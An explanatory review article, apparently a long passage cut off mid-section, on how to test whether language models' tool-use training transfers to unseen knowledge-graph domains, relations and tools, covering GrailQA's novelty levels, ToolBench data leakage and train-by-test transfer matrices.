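# Testing whether tool-use skills carry over to unseen domains and question types

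## What could a model learn when it is trained to use a tool?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Without tools, it can answer a question only from its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training. Tool use adds an outside source. The model writes a short command, called a tool call, in an agreed format. Another program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The tool may be a search engine, a code interpreter, a booking system or a database.

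Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that developers typically train a model to use tools on a few kinds of task and then deploy it on many more. Developers want the training to produce a tool-use skill, meaning a procedure for choosing calls, reading the results and building an answer from them that also works on material the model has not seen. Right answers alone are poor evidence of such a skill, because a model can reach them in several ways, some of which don't work outside the training material.

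### The loop and the graph

Tool-using models mostly work in a loop. *GraphDancer* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and then exactly one call. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result, or an error message if the call was faulty. The model can see earlier rounds, so a later call can use a name that an earlier call returned. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer. After ten rounds, the software switches the tool off and the model has to answer with what it has.

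The tool in *GraphDancer* reads a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity, such as (Chicago, located in, Illinois). A relation type is the kind of link a triple expresses, such as "located in", "directed by" or "treats", and a graph's schema is the list of relation types, classes and fields it uses. A graph about films and a graph about diseases may share no relation types, but the same few commands can search either one because both consist of triples. An experimenter can therefore change the subject without changing the tool, which is hard to do with, say, two companies' booking systems.

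### A film question from start to finish

A model could learn to answer questions about films, for example. MetaQA, a public collection of such questions, comes with a film graph that has only nine relation types. *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024) lists them as a film's director, writer, actors, year, language, genre, tags, IMDb rating and number of IMDb votes.

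*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced KG-R1, a system whose four commands can serve as the tool. Each command looks one link away from an entity. `get_tail_relations` lists the relation types that lead out of the entity, and `get_head_relations` lists those that lead into it. `get_tail_entities` follows a relation forwards, for instance from a film to its director, and `get_head_entities` follows it backwards, from the director to the films. Together they can follow any path in any graph of triples, and a path of *n* links needs at most *n* + 1 calls.

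One MetaQA question, which *KG-GPT* (2023) reproduces, asks which films have the same director as *The Duellists*. On a copy of the graph cut down to a handful of films, a complete run might look like this:

| Round | Reasoning | Call or answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The director is needed. Which relations does this film have? | `get_tail_relations(The Duellists)` | `directed_by`, `release_year`, `starred_actors` |
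| 2 | `directed_by` fits. | `get_tail_entities(The Duellists, directed_by)` | Ridley Scott |
| 3 | Now find the films that point to the same director. | `get_head_entities(directed_by, Ridley Scott)` | The Counselor, The Duellists |
| 4 | The question already names *The Duellists*, so leave it out. | Answer: The Counselor | |

This is a chained lookup, a series of lookups in which each uses the result of the one before. A plain lookup question is easier because one stored record contains the answer. For example, "Who directed *Kismet*?" needs only the triple (Kismet, directed_by, William Dieterle). A non-lookup question is one whose answer isn't in any record. "Which director has the most films in the graph?" requires counting and comparing over many records. "What did *Kismet* cost to make?" is also a non-lookup question, since none of the nine relation types covers budgets, and the correct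 response is that the graph doesn't contain this information.

Which questions count as easy depends partly on the tool. Bai and colleagues include a command that returns the number of an entity's neighbours, so they class "How many papers did this author write?" as easy. With KG-R1's four commands, the model would have to fetch the list of papers and count them itself.

### Two ways to train, and what neither checks

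Training starts from a base model, which is the model before this training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example transcripts. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, had a large teacher model answer questions over Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, with the route to each answer given as a hint. They kept a transcript only if the final answer was right and every call ran without error. They then trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the remaining transcripts. This changed its weights to make the teacher's calls and answers more probable. The model was not trained to reproduce the text that the tool returned.

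Reinforcement learning (RL) works from the model's own attempts. A rule scores each attempt, and training makes the better ones more probable. In a common recipe, which Liu and colleagues use, the model tries the same question several times, and attempt *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, receives the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of all *R*) / (standard deviation of all *R*).

If two attempts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

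SFT and RL may differ in how well their results carry over to new subjects, but neither checks how the model arrived at the right text. The reward in *GraphDancer* adds 0.8 for an answer that matches the reference and 0.2 for a well-formed transcript, or is 0.1 if both fail but the transcript contains an answer. The reward is the same whether the model found the answer with the tool or remembered it. Some designs partly address this. Sun and colleagues give no reward unless the model has made at least one call, and KG-R1 adds a bonus when the correct answer appears in the retrieved material. A model could still meet both conditions and take its answer from memory.

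### From films to medicine

The film-trained model could now be given a medical graph, with the same four commands but no further training. GRBench, the benchmark behind *GraphDancer*, includes a realistic example, a healthcare graph that comes from a biomedical resource called Hetionet. According to *GraphScout* (2026), this graph has about 47,000 nodes and 4 million links, and its eleven kinds of node include diseases, compounds, genes, symptoms and side effects. Suppose `treats` leads from a drug to a disease, `causes` from a drug to a side effect, and `has_symptom` from a disease to a symptom.

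The film training could have left at least four different things in the model, and they predict different results:

| What the model learned | New film question | "Which drugs treat the same disease as metformin?" | "What side effects do drugs for type 2 diabetes cause?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film facts | Right, if the weights hold the fact | No better than the base model | No better than the base model |
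| The film relation and tool names | Usually right | Errors, from requests for film relations | Errors, from requests for film relations |
| A fixed sequence of calls | Right, if the question has a familiar shape | Right, since the shape is the same | Wrong, since the path starts in the other direction |
| A general procedure for finding relations, choosing one and following it | Right | Right | Right, if the relation names are intelligible |

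Film facts can enter the weights even when the tool's results stay out of the calculation, because the model writes some of those facts itself. It writes "Ridley Scott" in its third call and "The Counselor" in its answer, and training makes those words more probable after a question about *The Duellists*. Many facts are also in the weights before this training starts. Sun and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model, before any of their training and without a graph, answered up to 62.2% of the questions in WebQSP, a standard set over Freebase. Giving the untrained model the search tool lowered its score to about 50%, and SFT and RL then raised it to 91.7%. So the model could already answer from memory many of the questions it later answered with the tool.

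Renaming actions can reveal whether a model relies on their names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that had learned a shopping simulator in which one action was called `click`. After the researchers renamed it `press`, a trained model kept sending `click`, even though the simulator told it that only `find` and `press` were valid. The film-trained model would make a similar mistake if it asked the medical graph who directed metformin. Models can also rely on other surface features. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that RL-trained models can pick a tool because of an incidental prompt cue that accompanied it in training, although the habit largely disappeared once the cue and tool coincided less than about 80% of the time.

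A memorised sequence of steps is harder to detect. The metformin question goes forwards along one relation and then back along it, as the *Duellists* question does, so a model that had only learned "list, forwards, backwards" would get it right. The diabetes question has to go backwards first, from the disease to its drugs, and then forwards to their side effects. If all the chained questions in training had the *Duellists* shape, a model that had memorised their sequence would go from diabetes to its symptoms, then back to other diseases that share them, and answer with a list of diseases. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a failure of this kind in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* when they reversed the order in which two tools depended on each other and stated the new order in the documentation. Accuracy fell steeply whether the models had been trained with SFT or RL, and the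 models often proceeded as if the old order still held. The researchers also moved their models from address queries to medical registration but kept the underlying chain of steps. This is a fair test of whether a model copes with new vocabulary, but it would not reveal a memorised order of steps.

Developers hope the model learns the general procedure, but even that does not guarantee a right answer. The model also has to recognise that `treats` is the relation to follow, and for that it relies on medical vocabulary from its earlier training. If the relations had names such as `R17` and no descriptions, a model with a sound procedure would still have to guess which one to follow.

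### Why "skill or memory" is a matter of degree

A model may not fit neatly into one row of the table. Gu and colleagues measured scores with the original action names and with two sets of new ones. In a simulated science laboratory, training raised the score of the model Qwen3-8B by 26 points under the original names, but by only about 10 points, on average, under the new ones. In the shopping simulator, the same model gained 76 points under the original names and 69 under the new ones. The habits it learned through the same training method thus depended mostly on the action names in the laboratory, but mostly carried over to new names in the shopping simulator.

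*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, found no clear line between memorising and generalising. It proposed a scale instead, on which repeating a fact needs no generalisation, imitating a person's style needs some, and writing a new story needs a lot. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves "memorisation" for near-exact retrieval that fails if the wording changes more than slightly, and warns against applying the word to every correct recall. By that standard, a model that has learned "for questions about a shared director, go forwards and then back" has learned a narrow procedure and has not memorised anything, because the rule works for any film.

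Evidence from inside models is divided on how separate memorisation is from generalisation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal computations of models that had memorised wrongly labelled examples and found that memorisation was built on top of the general mechanism, which kept running underneath. The earlier *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found more separation. Models often drew on training documents that contained the answer when answering factual questions, but on documents that demonstrated a similar procedure when reasoning. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) treats memorisation and generalisation as distinct solutions that a model can switch between. Even if that is right, the measured result is still a matter of degree, because a test score averages over hundreds of questions, some of which the model may answer one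 way and some the other.

### Why new film questions cannot settle it

The obvious check is in-domain testing, which means keeping some film questions out of training and testing the model on them. But as the table shows, any of the four things can produce a right answer to a new film question. The problem is worse with MetaQA because its chained questions come from predefined templates, as *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) notes, so a "new" question may be an old one with another title in the slot. Its answer key is also faulty. *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions* (2019) reports suspected errors in 3,357 of the 14,274 three-link test questions, and a manual check of about half of these found the key wrong. A model that reads the graph correctly would lose marks on those questions.

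Out-of-domain testing uses a domain that was left out of training. In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, in-domain scores rose during RL while success in unseen environments fell. They add that much of the published evidence for "RL generalization" comes from in-domain tests.

Studies also differ in what they call a domain. Liu and colleagues use the word for a whole environment with its own actions and goals, such as a web shop or a box-pushing puzzle, and they would count a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain. Bai and colleagues use it for a graph with its own entities and schema. They trained on academic and biomedical graphs and tested on graphs about e-commerce, literature and law, with the same four commands throughout. The film-to-medicine example uses the word in this second sense, where having memorised the command names does not hurt a model when the subject changes.

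## What exactly must be kept out of training?

"Unseen" can mean very different things. When the film-trained model moves to the medical graph, it meets new entities, new relation types and a new schema all at once, while the four commands stay the same. A single score on the medical questions would not show which of these changes the model coped with. To find out, an experimenter has to decide what to keep out of training, and the options run roughly from small changes to large ones:

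| What is new | Example, for a model trained on film questions | What the model can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Whose film is *Kismet*?", after training on "Who directed *Kismet*?" | Everything but the phrasing |
| Entities | "Who directed *Alien*?", when no training question involved that film | Relations, question shape, commands |
| Combination of known relations | "When did the other films by the writer of *Kismet* come out?", when training used writers and years only in separate questions | Each relation on its own, commands |
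| Relation type | "Who composed the music for *Kismet*?", after the film graph gains a `music_by` relation | The rest of the schema, commands |
| Schema | The same films in a graph that links each film to a "credit" record, and the credit to a person and a job | The subject, commands |
| Tool | The film graph behind a single command that accepts a written query | The subject, the schema |
| Tool category | A drug-interaction checker, after training on film databases only | General habits, such as reading the documentation |
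| Domain | The medical graph, with its diseases, drugs and `treats` relation | Commands, perhaps the question shape |

These steps are not strictly ordered, because a test can pair a new tool with old facts or an old tool with a new domain. In the previous section, the medical question about metformin has a familiar shape and the one about diabetes does not. An experimenter could move from films to medicine in stages: film questions about a held-out relation, then the film facts under another schema, then medical questions of a familiar shape, then medical questions of a new shape. If the questions were otherwise equally hard, the stage at which the score dropped would show what the training had failed to teach.

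### GrailQA's three levels

GrailQA is a set of 64,331 questions over Freebase, and its formal definitions of novelty are still in use in 2026. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond I.I.D*, based them on each question's logical form, the formal query that answers it. Let *S* be the set of all schema items, which here means relation types, classes and functions such as counting. Let *T* be the items that occur in at least one training question, and *S*(*q*) the items in the logical form of question *q*. The three levels are:

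- I.i.d. (independent and identically distributed): *S*(*q*) ⊆ *T* for every test question *q*, and the test questions follow the same distribution as the training questions.
- Compositional: *S*(*q*) ⊆ *T* for every *q*, but the logical form of *q* does not occur in training.
- Zero-shot: for every *q* there is at least one item *s* ∈ *S*(*q*) with *s* ∈ *S* ∖ *T*.

Entities are not schema items, so a question about a new film is still i.i.d. if its relations are familiar. New wording doesn't change the question's level either.

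A question counts as zero-shot if it involves at least one unseen item. If the film graph gained a `shot_in` relation, then "Which films by the director of *The Duellists* were shot in France?" would be zero-shot, even though a model trained on films can already find the director and the director's films. The diabetes question, in which every relation is new, would get the same label. Later papers sometimes describe the level as stricter than it is. *KBQA-R1* (2025) calls it the setting where "relations and compositions are unseen during training", while *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) more accurately refers to "relations or classes absent from training".

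GrailQA's actual split is stricter than the definition requires. Half of the validation and test questions come from domains absent from training, five for validation and ten for the test. A quarter have new logical forms, and the remaining quarter are a random sample. But a question can span two domains. GrailQA lists "Which tropical cyclone has affected Palau and part of Hong Kong?" under both location and meteorology, so if a split held out only meteorology, part of that question would still be familiar from training.

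Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, found the definitions unclear and reported that GrailQA does not fully follow them. Their own procedure for sorting questions compares only the *set* of schema items in a question with the sets in training. By that rule, the previous section's question about which films have the same director as *The Duellists* is i.i.d. if training includes "Who directed *Kismet*?", because both questions use only the relation `directed_by`. By the 2021 definition it would be compositional, because it follows the relation forward and then backward, which gives it a different logical form.

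GrailQA scores have risen a great deal since 2021. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that lowers a system's marks both for right answers it misses and for wrong answers it adds:

| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model with GloVe (2021) | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Ranking model with BERT (2021) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| KBQA-R1, fine-tuned (2025) | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
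| GAPD, fine-tuned (2026) | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, prompted only (2026) | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |

Although dated, the two 2021 rows are the best argument for having levels. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while BERT is a pre-trained language model that takes the surrounding words into account. The two versions tie on i.i.d. questions, but the BERT version leads by 22 points on zero-shot questions. Gu, Sadler and colleagues saw why in their other model, which writes the query piece by piece. When asked which home games the Oakland Raiders played, the BERT version of that model chose the right American football relation even though it had not seen it in training, while the GloVe version chose a relation for a team's stadium, which was in its training data.

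The last three rows come from *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), whose method uses the known correct queries to guide RL step by step. GAPD scores only 5 points lower on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, but this drop probably understates how much novelty hurts its performance. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had no fine-tuning on GrailQA, scores 13 points *higher* on the zero-shot questions, and the three other recent models that Sun, Xie and colleagues prompted show the same pattern. The i.i.d. and zero-shot labels mean little for these models, so the zero-shot questions are probably easier. GAPD beats Claude by 25 points on i.i.d. questions and by 7 on zero-shot ones, although the two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the effect of novelty exactly.

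### Why new relations are harder than new names

Some older experiments changed one thing at a time. They did not involve tool use, but they show how unequal the levels are. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) trained a model to find the answer to a question such as "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" in a given sentence, or report that the sentence didn't contain one. The data covered 120 relation types, with about ten question templates for each. One experiment held out entities, another held out one template per relation, and a third held out 24 whole relations.

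The model handled new entities well, with an F1 of about 89. New templates lowered its score from 86.6 to 83.1. On new relations, it scored only 39.6, or 41.1 when it answered three phrasings of each question and kept the most confident answer.

Another version of the model received an arbitrary code, such as R17, in place of the question. It scored 90.3 on new entities, slightly better than the version that read questions, but only 4.3 on new relations. If the test had included only new entities, the two versions would have seemed equally good, even though the one given codes had learned almost nothing it could apply to new relations.

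Even the 39.6 overstates how well the model interpreted new relations. In a sample of 60 answerable questions, it correctly answered 73% of those where a general clue about the type of answer was enough, such as that "when" calls for a date. It correctly answered 18% of those that needed a clue specific to the relation, such as that "tenor" is a type of voice. The groups were small, but the gap fits a model that had learned what answers tend to look like.

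Sidiropoulos, Voskarides and Kanoulas (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Simple Question Answering for Unseen Domains*, found the same weak point, relation prediction, in a system that answers lookup questions over Freebase. The system detects the entity's name, lists the entities it could refer to, predicts the relation and then selects a fact. The researchers held out one domain at a time from a set of six, including film, books and astronomy. Of the 60 wrong answers they inspected, 43 had the wrong relation. In 22 of these the system picked a similar relation in the new domain, and in 15 it picked a similar relation from outside that domain. The other steps worked fairly well on new domains.

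A domain counted as unseen if training contained no human-written questions about it, but the main method still trained on machine-written questions about that domain. The system predicted the right relation about 70% of the time with those questions and 30% without them, averaged over domains. Only the lower figure measures transfer to a domain that is absent from the training questions.

A whole new domain combines all these difficulties. *Multi-Relational Question Answering from Narratives* (Labutov, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presented TextWorlds, a program that simulates small worlds and writes stories about them. The five worlds covered meetings, homework, software engineering, a university department and shopping. The researchers trained question-answering models on four worlds and tested them on the fifth. On the simplest questions, which concern one relation and have one answer,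 the best model scored an F1 of 81.0 when trained and tested in the same world and 28.2 in a new one. On questions that combine three relations, its F1 fell from 69.1 to 17.7.

The size of the loss also depended on which world was held out. For questions about one relation with several answers, the same model scored 58.8 in the meeting world and 2.3 in the shopping world. A study that held out only one of these worlds would have reported moderate transfer if it chose meetings and almost none if it chose shopping.

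### How "unseen" tools got back into the training data

Tools can also be new to different degrees. *ToolLLM* (2023) describes ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web APIs, which are interfaces that let programs call online services. The ToolBench test has three levels. The instruction level uses new requests for tools that occur in training, the tool level uses new tools from a familiar category, and the category level uses tools from a category absent from training. For a model trained on one film database, these could be new requests for that database, a second film database and a medical database.

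ToolBench tests requests that need a single tool at all three levels. It tests requests that need several tools from one category at only the instruction and category levels, and requests that draw on a wider collection of tools at only the instruction level. StableToolBench, a later version, keeps these six test groups.

*STUN-Bench* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) checked whether the "unseen" tools were absent from the pool of example requests that comes with ToolBench. Developers use this pool of 196,023 items to train retrievers, programs that search a large catalogue and pass a few candidate tools to a language model. The pool contained all 765 StableToolBench test requests, identical except for capitals and spacing. It also contained other requests labelled with each of the 172 correct tools in the tool and category groups for single-tool requests.

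Deleting the copied test requests is not enough, because the wording of the remaining requests can still reveal the correct tool. The researchers removed 1,916 exact and near copies and then trained a simple classifier that looks only at which words a request contains. It chose a correct tool for 81.7% of the test requests, 23 points above the best of their systems that used a language model. Another model had written the pool's requests from the tool descriptions, so requests for the same tool share many of the words in its description.

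STUN-Bench therefore removes the tools as well, using two rules. The label rule deleted the 20,289 items that list one of the 172 held-out tools as a correct answer. The mention rule deleted another 83,114 items that contain the name of a held-out tool anywhere, including in the attached descriptions of tools and categories. This left 90,704 items for training and 309 test requests that only held-out tools can satisfy. The word-based classifier scores zero on those requests because it can only predict tools that appear in its training data.

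The label rule mattered far more than the mention rule, even though it removed a quarter as many items. In one set-up, the correct held-out tool was among the five candidates for 32.1% of requests with the label rule alone and for 33.3% with both rules. With the mention rule alone, the figure was 77.5%, because requests labelled with the held-out tools remained in the training data.

How far the results moved depended on what the researchers compared:

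| Comparison | Held-out tools in the training data | Held-out tools removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever trained on equal amounts of data: correct tool in the top five, held-out requests | 92.9% | 87.3% |
| ToolBench's own retriever recipe: same measure, tool group | 69.6% | 33.0% |
| ToolBench's own retriever recipe: same measure, category group | 77.7% | 30.7% |
| Shared past requests added to the tool descriptions: correct tool chosen, all requests | 58.7% | 42.2% |

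In the second and third rows, a random sample of the same size caused no drop, so the drop came from losing those particular tools. These rows do not correct a published number, because the retrained retriever never matched the released one's scores. In the last row, descriptions alone lead to the correct tool for 52.8% of requests. Compared with that baseline, shared past requests look helpful on the leaky data but harmful on the clean data.

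The audit covers only the step of finding a tool. In ToolBench's main generalisation experiment, the language model received the correct APIs and did not have to search for them, so Chakraborty and colleagues draw no conclusion about that result. They also looked at sixteen published methods that learn from ToolBench data, and found only two whose papers report excluding the test requests and only two whose papers report excluding the held-out tools.

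Averages can hide the problem even after a proper split. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same 172 tools and reports separate scores for the held-out tools and the others. Adding past requests to the search index raised the share of requests with a correct tool in the top five from 65.8% to 80.1% for the other tools, but lowered it from 73.3% to 40.0% for the held-out tools.

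Question templates leak in much the same way. LC-QuAD's questions about the DBpedia graph are built from templates, and Jiang and Usbeck classified only 7 of its 1,000 test questions as zero-shot. When they split the data again by level of generalization, the F1 of TeBaQA, which fills in query templates, fell to zero because it had depended on templates that appeared in both the original training and test sets.

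### Near-synonyms and what the base model already knew

A split by name can also miss overlaps in meaning. Holding out `treats` achieves little if the training data includes a pharmacy graph with the relation `indicated_for`, or stores the same link backwards as `treated_by`. Freebase has such inverse pairs, which *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* merges before counting schema items. A synonym would count as unseen under GrailQA's set definitions, because they are based on the items rather than their meanings.

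Sidiropoulos and colleagues argue that holding out a whole domain is a harder test than holding out single relations, because similar wordings are less likely to remain in training. They also chose domains whose relations are worded unlike those of the other domains, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by relying on near-synonyms. Familiar relations can still mislead a model. When their question generator had to produce a question about the author of a book, it produced one about "the director of the book".

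Some tools also do nearly the same job as others. Two annotators checked 50 of STUN-Bench's held-out requests and found that for 10 of them, another tool in the catalogue would have served at least as well as the official answer. A held-out tool may therefore have a close equivalent in training. A model can also lose marks for choosing a suitable tool that isn't the official answer.

None of these splits controls what the base model was trained on before the training under study. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their "truly unseen" tools, though absent from the shared examples and their retriever's training data, may have appeared in pretraining. GrailQA's questions have been public since 2021, so a current model's pretraining data may include them, along with the Freebase facts that answer them.

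Not all of this exposure spoils a test. BERT's 22-point advantage on zero-shot questions came from general knowledge of language, which the film-trained model also needs to recognise `treats`. Exposure to the answers does spoil a test, and no split of the training data can rule it out, so the test needs separate controls for remembered answers.

### What a paper should state about its split

To judge a result on "unseen" material, a reader needs to know:

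- what is new in the test questions (wording, entities, combinations, relations, schema, tools, categories or domain) and what stays familiar;
- whether one new relation or tool is enough for a question to count as unseen, or whether all of them must be new;
- which parts of the system the exclusion covers, including any retriever, store of past examples or machine-written training questions;
- how the researchers searched for copies, paraphrases, shared templates, inverse relations and near-synonyms, how many items they removed, and where to find the list;
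- the scores for held-out and familiar material separately, and for each held-out domain;
- how well a simple word-matching method does after training on the same data;
- when the test data became public, and what the researchers know about the base model's earlier exposure to it.

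## How should transfer be scored, and compared with what?

Most researchers start measuring transfer with a train-by-test matrix. They train one copy of the base model on each domain and test every copy on every domain. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores, and the other cells hold the out-of-domain scores.

Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the score on domain *j* of the model trained on domain *i*, and let *B*ⱼ be the base model's score on domain *j*. Then:

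- The held-in gain of model *i* is *S*ᵢᵢ − *B*ᵢ.
- The held-out gain of model *i* on domain *j* is *S*ᵢⱼ − *B*ⱼ, where *j* is not *i*. Studies often report the mean over all the held-out domains.

### A matrix of five environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a matrix for five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA has the model answer questions with a search engine, TextCraft has it craft items from the game Minecraft, AlfWorld sets household tasks, and BabyAI is a grid world where the model finds and moves objects. The environments differ in their actions as well as their subjects, so moving between them is a bigger change than moving from films to medicine.

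The researchers used RL on two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The score is the average over eight attempts at each task. These are the results for the 7B model, rounded to one decimal place, with in-domain scores in bold:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Held-in gain | Mean held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
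| Nothing (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | +21.8 | −3.2 |

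The five trained models had an average held-in gain of 41.5 points and an average held-out gain of 3.4. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3. Most of what these models gained was therefore useful only in the environment where they trained. A large held-in gain also did not predict a large held-out gain. The AlfWorld model improved the most in its own environment but ranked fourth of five elsewhere.

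### What the summary numbers hide

Xi and colleagues also report an overall gain, which averages all five columns. The AlfWorld model has the highest overall gain of the 7B models, +15.59, because its very large held-in gain makes up for a small held-out one. Reporting only an average over "all domains" can therefore hide weak transfer.

Another option is to divide the held-out gain by the held-in gain, which gives the share of the improvement that carried over. The SearchQA model has the highest ratio, 0.40, against 0.14 for the TextCraft model, even though the TextCraft model has the larger held-out gain. The SearchQA model's ratio is higher only because training on SearchQA helped so little in SearchQA itself. The ratio becomes unstable when the held-in gain is close to zero, and a smaller held-in gain can raise it.

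Means over held-out domains hide differences between the domains. The four models that did not train on BabyAI gained 10.6 points there on average, but the four that did not train on SearchQA gained nothing there. BabyAI accounts for about three-fifths of all the held-out improvement in the table. The rows are also hard to compare, because only the BabyAI model's held-out mean leaves out BabyAI, where gains were largest.

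A point is also worth more in some domains than in others. The base model already scores 67 in BabyAI, so no model can gain more than 33 points there. In SearchQA the scale has plenty of room, but even direct training adds only 15 points. One remedy is to divide each held-out gain by the gain of the model trained on that domain:

share recovered = (*S*ᵢⱼ − *B*ⱼ) / (*S*ⱼⱼ − *B*ⱼ)

The SearchQA model gained more points in WebShop (18.5) than in BabyAI (13.3), but it recovered a smaller share of the possible gain in WebShop (32%) than in BabyAI (61%). Both measures are useful, because the point gain shows users how many more tasks will succeed, while the share shows researchers how far the training substituted for direct practice.

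Low starting scores cause the opposite problem, since a score that begins near zero can barely drop. Liu and colleagues found that their base model scored near zero in two of four environments and gave it some preliminary training before they measured transfer.

They then compared training environments by rank. In each held-out environment, the best model gets 1, the next best 2, and so on, and a model's score is the sum of its ranks. Ranking keeps an environment with large score differences from dominating the total, but it discards the size of every difference and leaves out the base model. A model trained in a simulated science laboratory came first with 3, the best possible score, even though it did worse than the base model in all three held-out environments: 19.8 against 21.9, 35.8 against 38.3, and 12.0 against 14.1. It ranked first because the other models had generally lost more.

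Percentage changes can mislead for a similar reason. In the same study, a change to the training text improved a shop-trained model's mean out-of-domain success by 33.4%, but this was a rise from 13.3 to 17.7 points, still slightly below the model's score of 18.0 before RL. The least misleading report is the whole matrix, including the base model's row.

### One large loss among four results

The BabyAI row shows how much can hang on one cell. The 7B model trained on BabyAI has these held-out gains:

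| WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | −3.23 |

Without WebShop, the mean would be +1.80, which suggests a slight benefit instead of harm.

A reader may want to know what the mean says about environments in general. Suppose the four were a random sample. The standard deviation of the gains is 10.5 points, and the multiplier for a 95% interval with four values is 3.18, so the interval is

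−3.23 ± 3.18 × 10.5 / √4 = −3.23 ± 16.7,

or from about −20 to +13.5. Four environments cannot even establish whether the average effect is good or bad.

The interval is only illustrative. Xi and colleagues chose the environments from an existing collection, and it is unclear what wider population they could represent. The formula assumes that gains roughly follow a bell curve, but four values, one of them extreme, cannot support that assumption. All four gains come from a single trained model, so the spread between them does not measure how much a second training run would differ.

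The loss in WebShop is much more certain than the mean. The test has 200 WebShop tasks, each scored between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the difference would be at most about 4 points even if the two models' scores varied independently. The gain of 5.62 in TextCraft was measured on 100 tasks, for which the same bound is about 7 points, so it could easily be noise.

The cause of the loss is less clear. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI supplies the available actions at each step, and argue that the model came to depend on this help and then failed without it. But the other three environments don't supply the available actions either, and the model did not collapse there. The 3B model also gained 13 points in WebShop after the same BabyAI training. Still, the harm to the 7B model recurred when the researchers started from models already trained on TextCraft, AlfWorld or SearchQA.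 Further training on BabyAI lowered their WebShop scores by 15.3, 8.6 and 2.7 points. The paper's first version called transfer to unseen environments "weaker" than transfer within an environment. The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which fits these results better.

### Five comparisons

A held-out gain compares the trained model with the base model, but there is more than one way to test a base model, and training can raise a score without teaching anything about the tool. Five comparisons separate the main possibilities:

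| Compare the trained model with | Explanation this can rule out |
|---|---|
| The base model without the tool | The model already knew the answers |
| The base model with the tool | Access to the tool, rather than training, produced the improvement |
| A model given the same training without the tool | Practice on the questions improved the model in general |
| A model trained on format alone | The model only learned to write calls and answers that the software can read |
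| A model trained on the target domain | A low score reflects a domain that nobody could learn in this set-up |

The closed-book score partly checks for remembered answers, but it cannot replace the score of an untrained model with the tool, because tools help even without training. Lin and Xu (2025) prove this with an extreme case in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. If a correct answer contains an unpredictable string of *m* bits that only the tool can compute, a model without the tool has to guess it, with a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. A model with the tool needs one call. They also argue that, in practice, a few dozen tokens of code can check ten million numbers, whereas writing out each check would exceed any limit on the model's text. A study that compares a trained model with the tool to a base model without it may therefore report a large gain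 even if the training contributed nothing.

A tool can also make an untrained model worse. *Search-on-Graph-R1* reported this for questions over Freebase, and *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes in two models that read both images and text, using a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4 without the tool and 42.2 with it. When the prompt described the tool but forbade the model to call it, the score was 42.6. The description seems to have caused most of the drop, although the ban may have contributed. If training then teaches the model not to be distracted, its score with the tool rises by several points, even if it never makes a useful call.

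To separate these effects, Ma and colleagues tested the models at 21 points during RL, each time with and without the tool. If *G* is the score with the tool minus the score without it, then

change with the tool = change without the tool + change in *G*.

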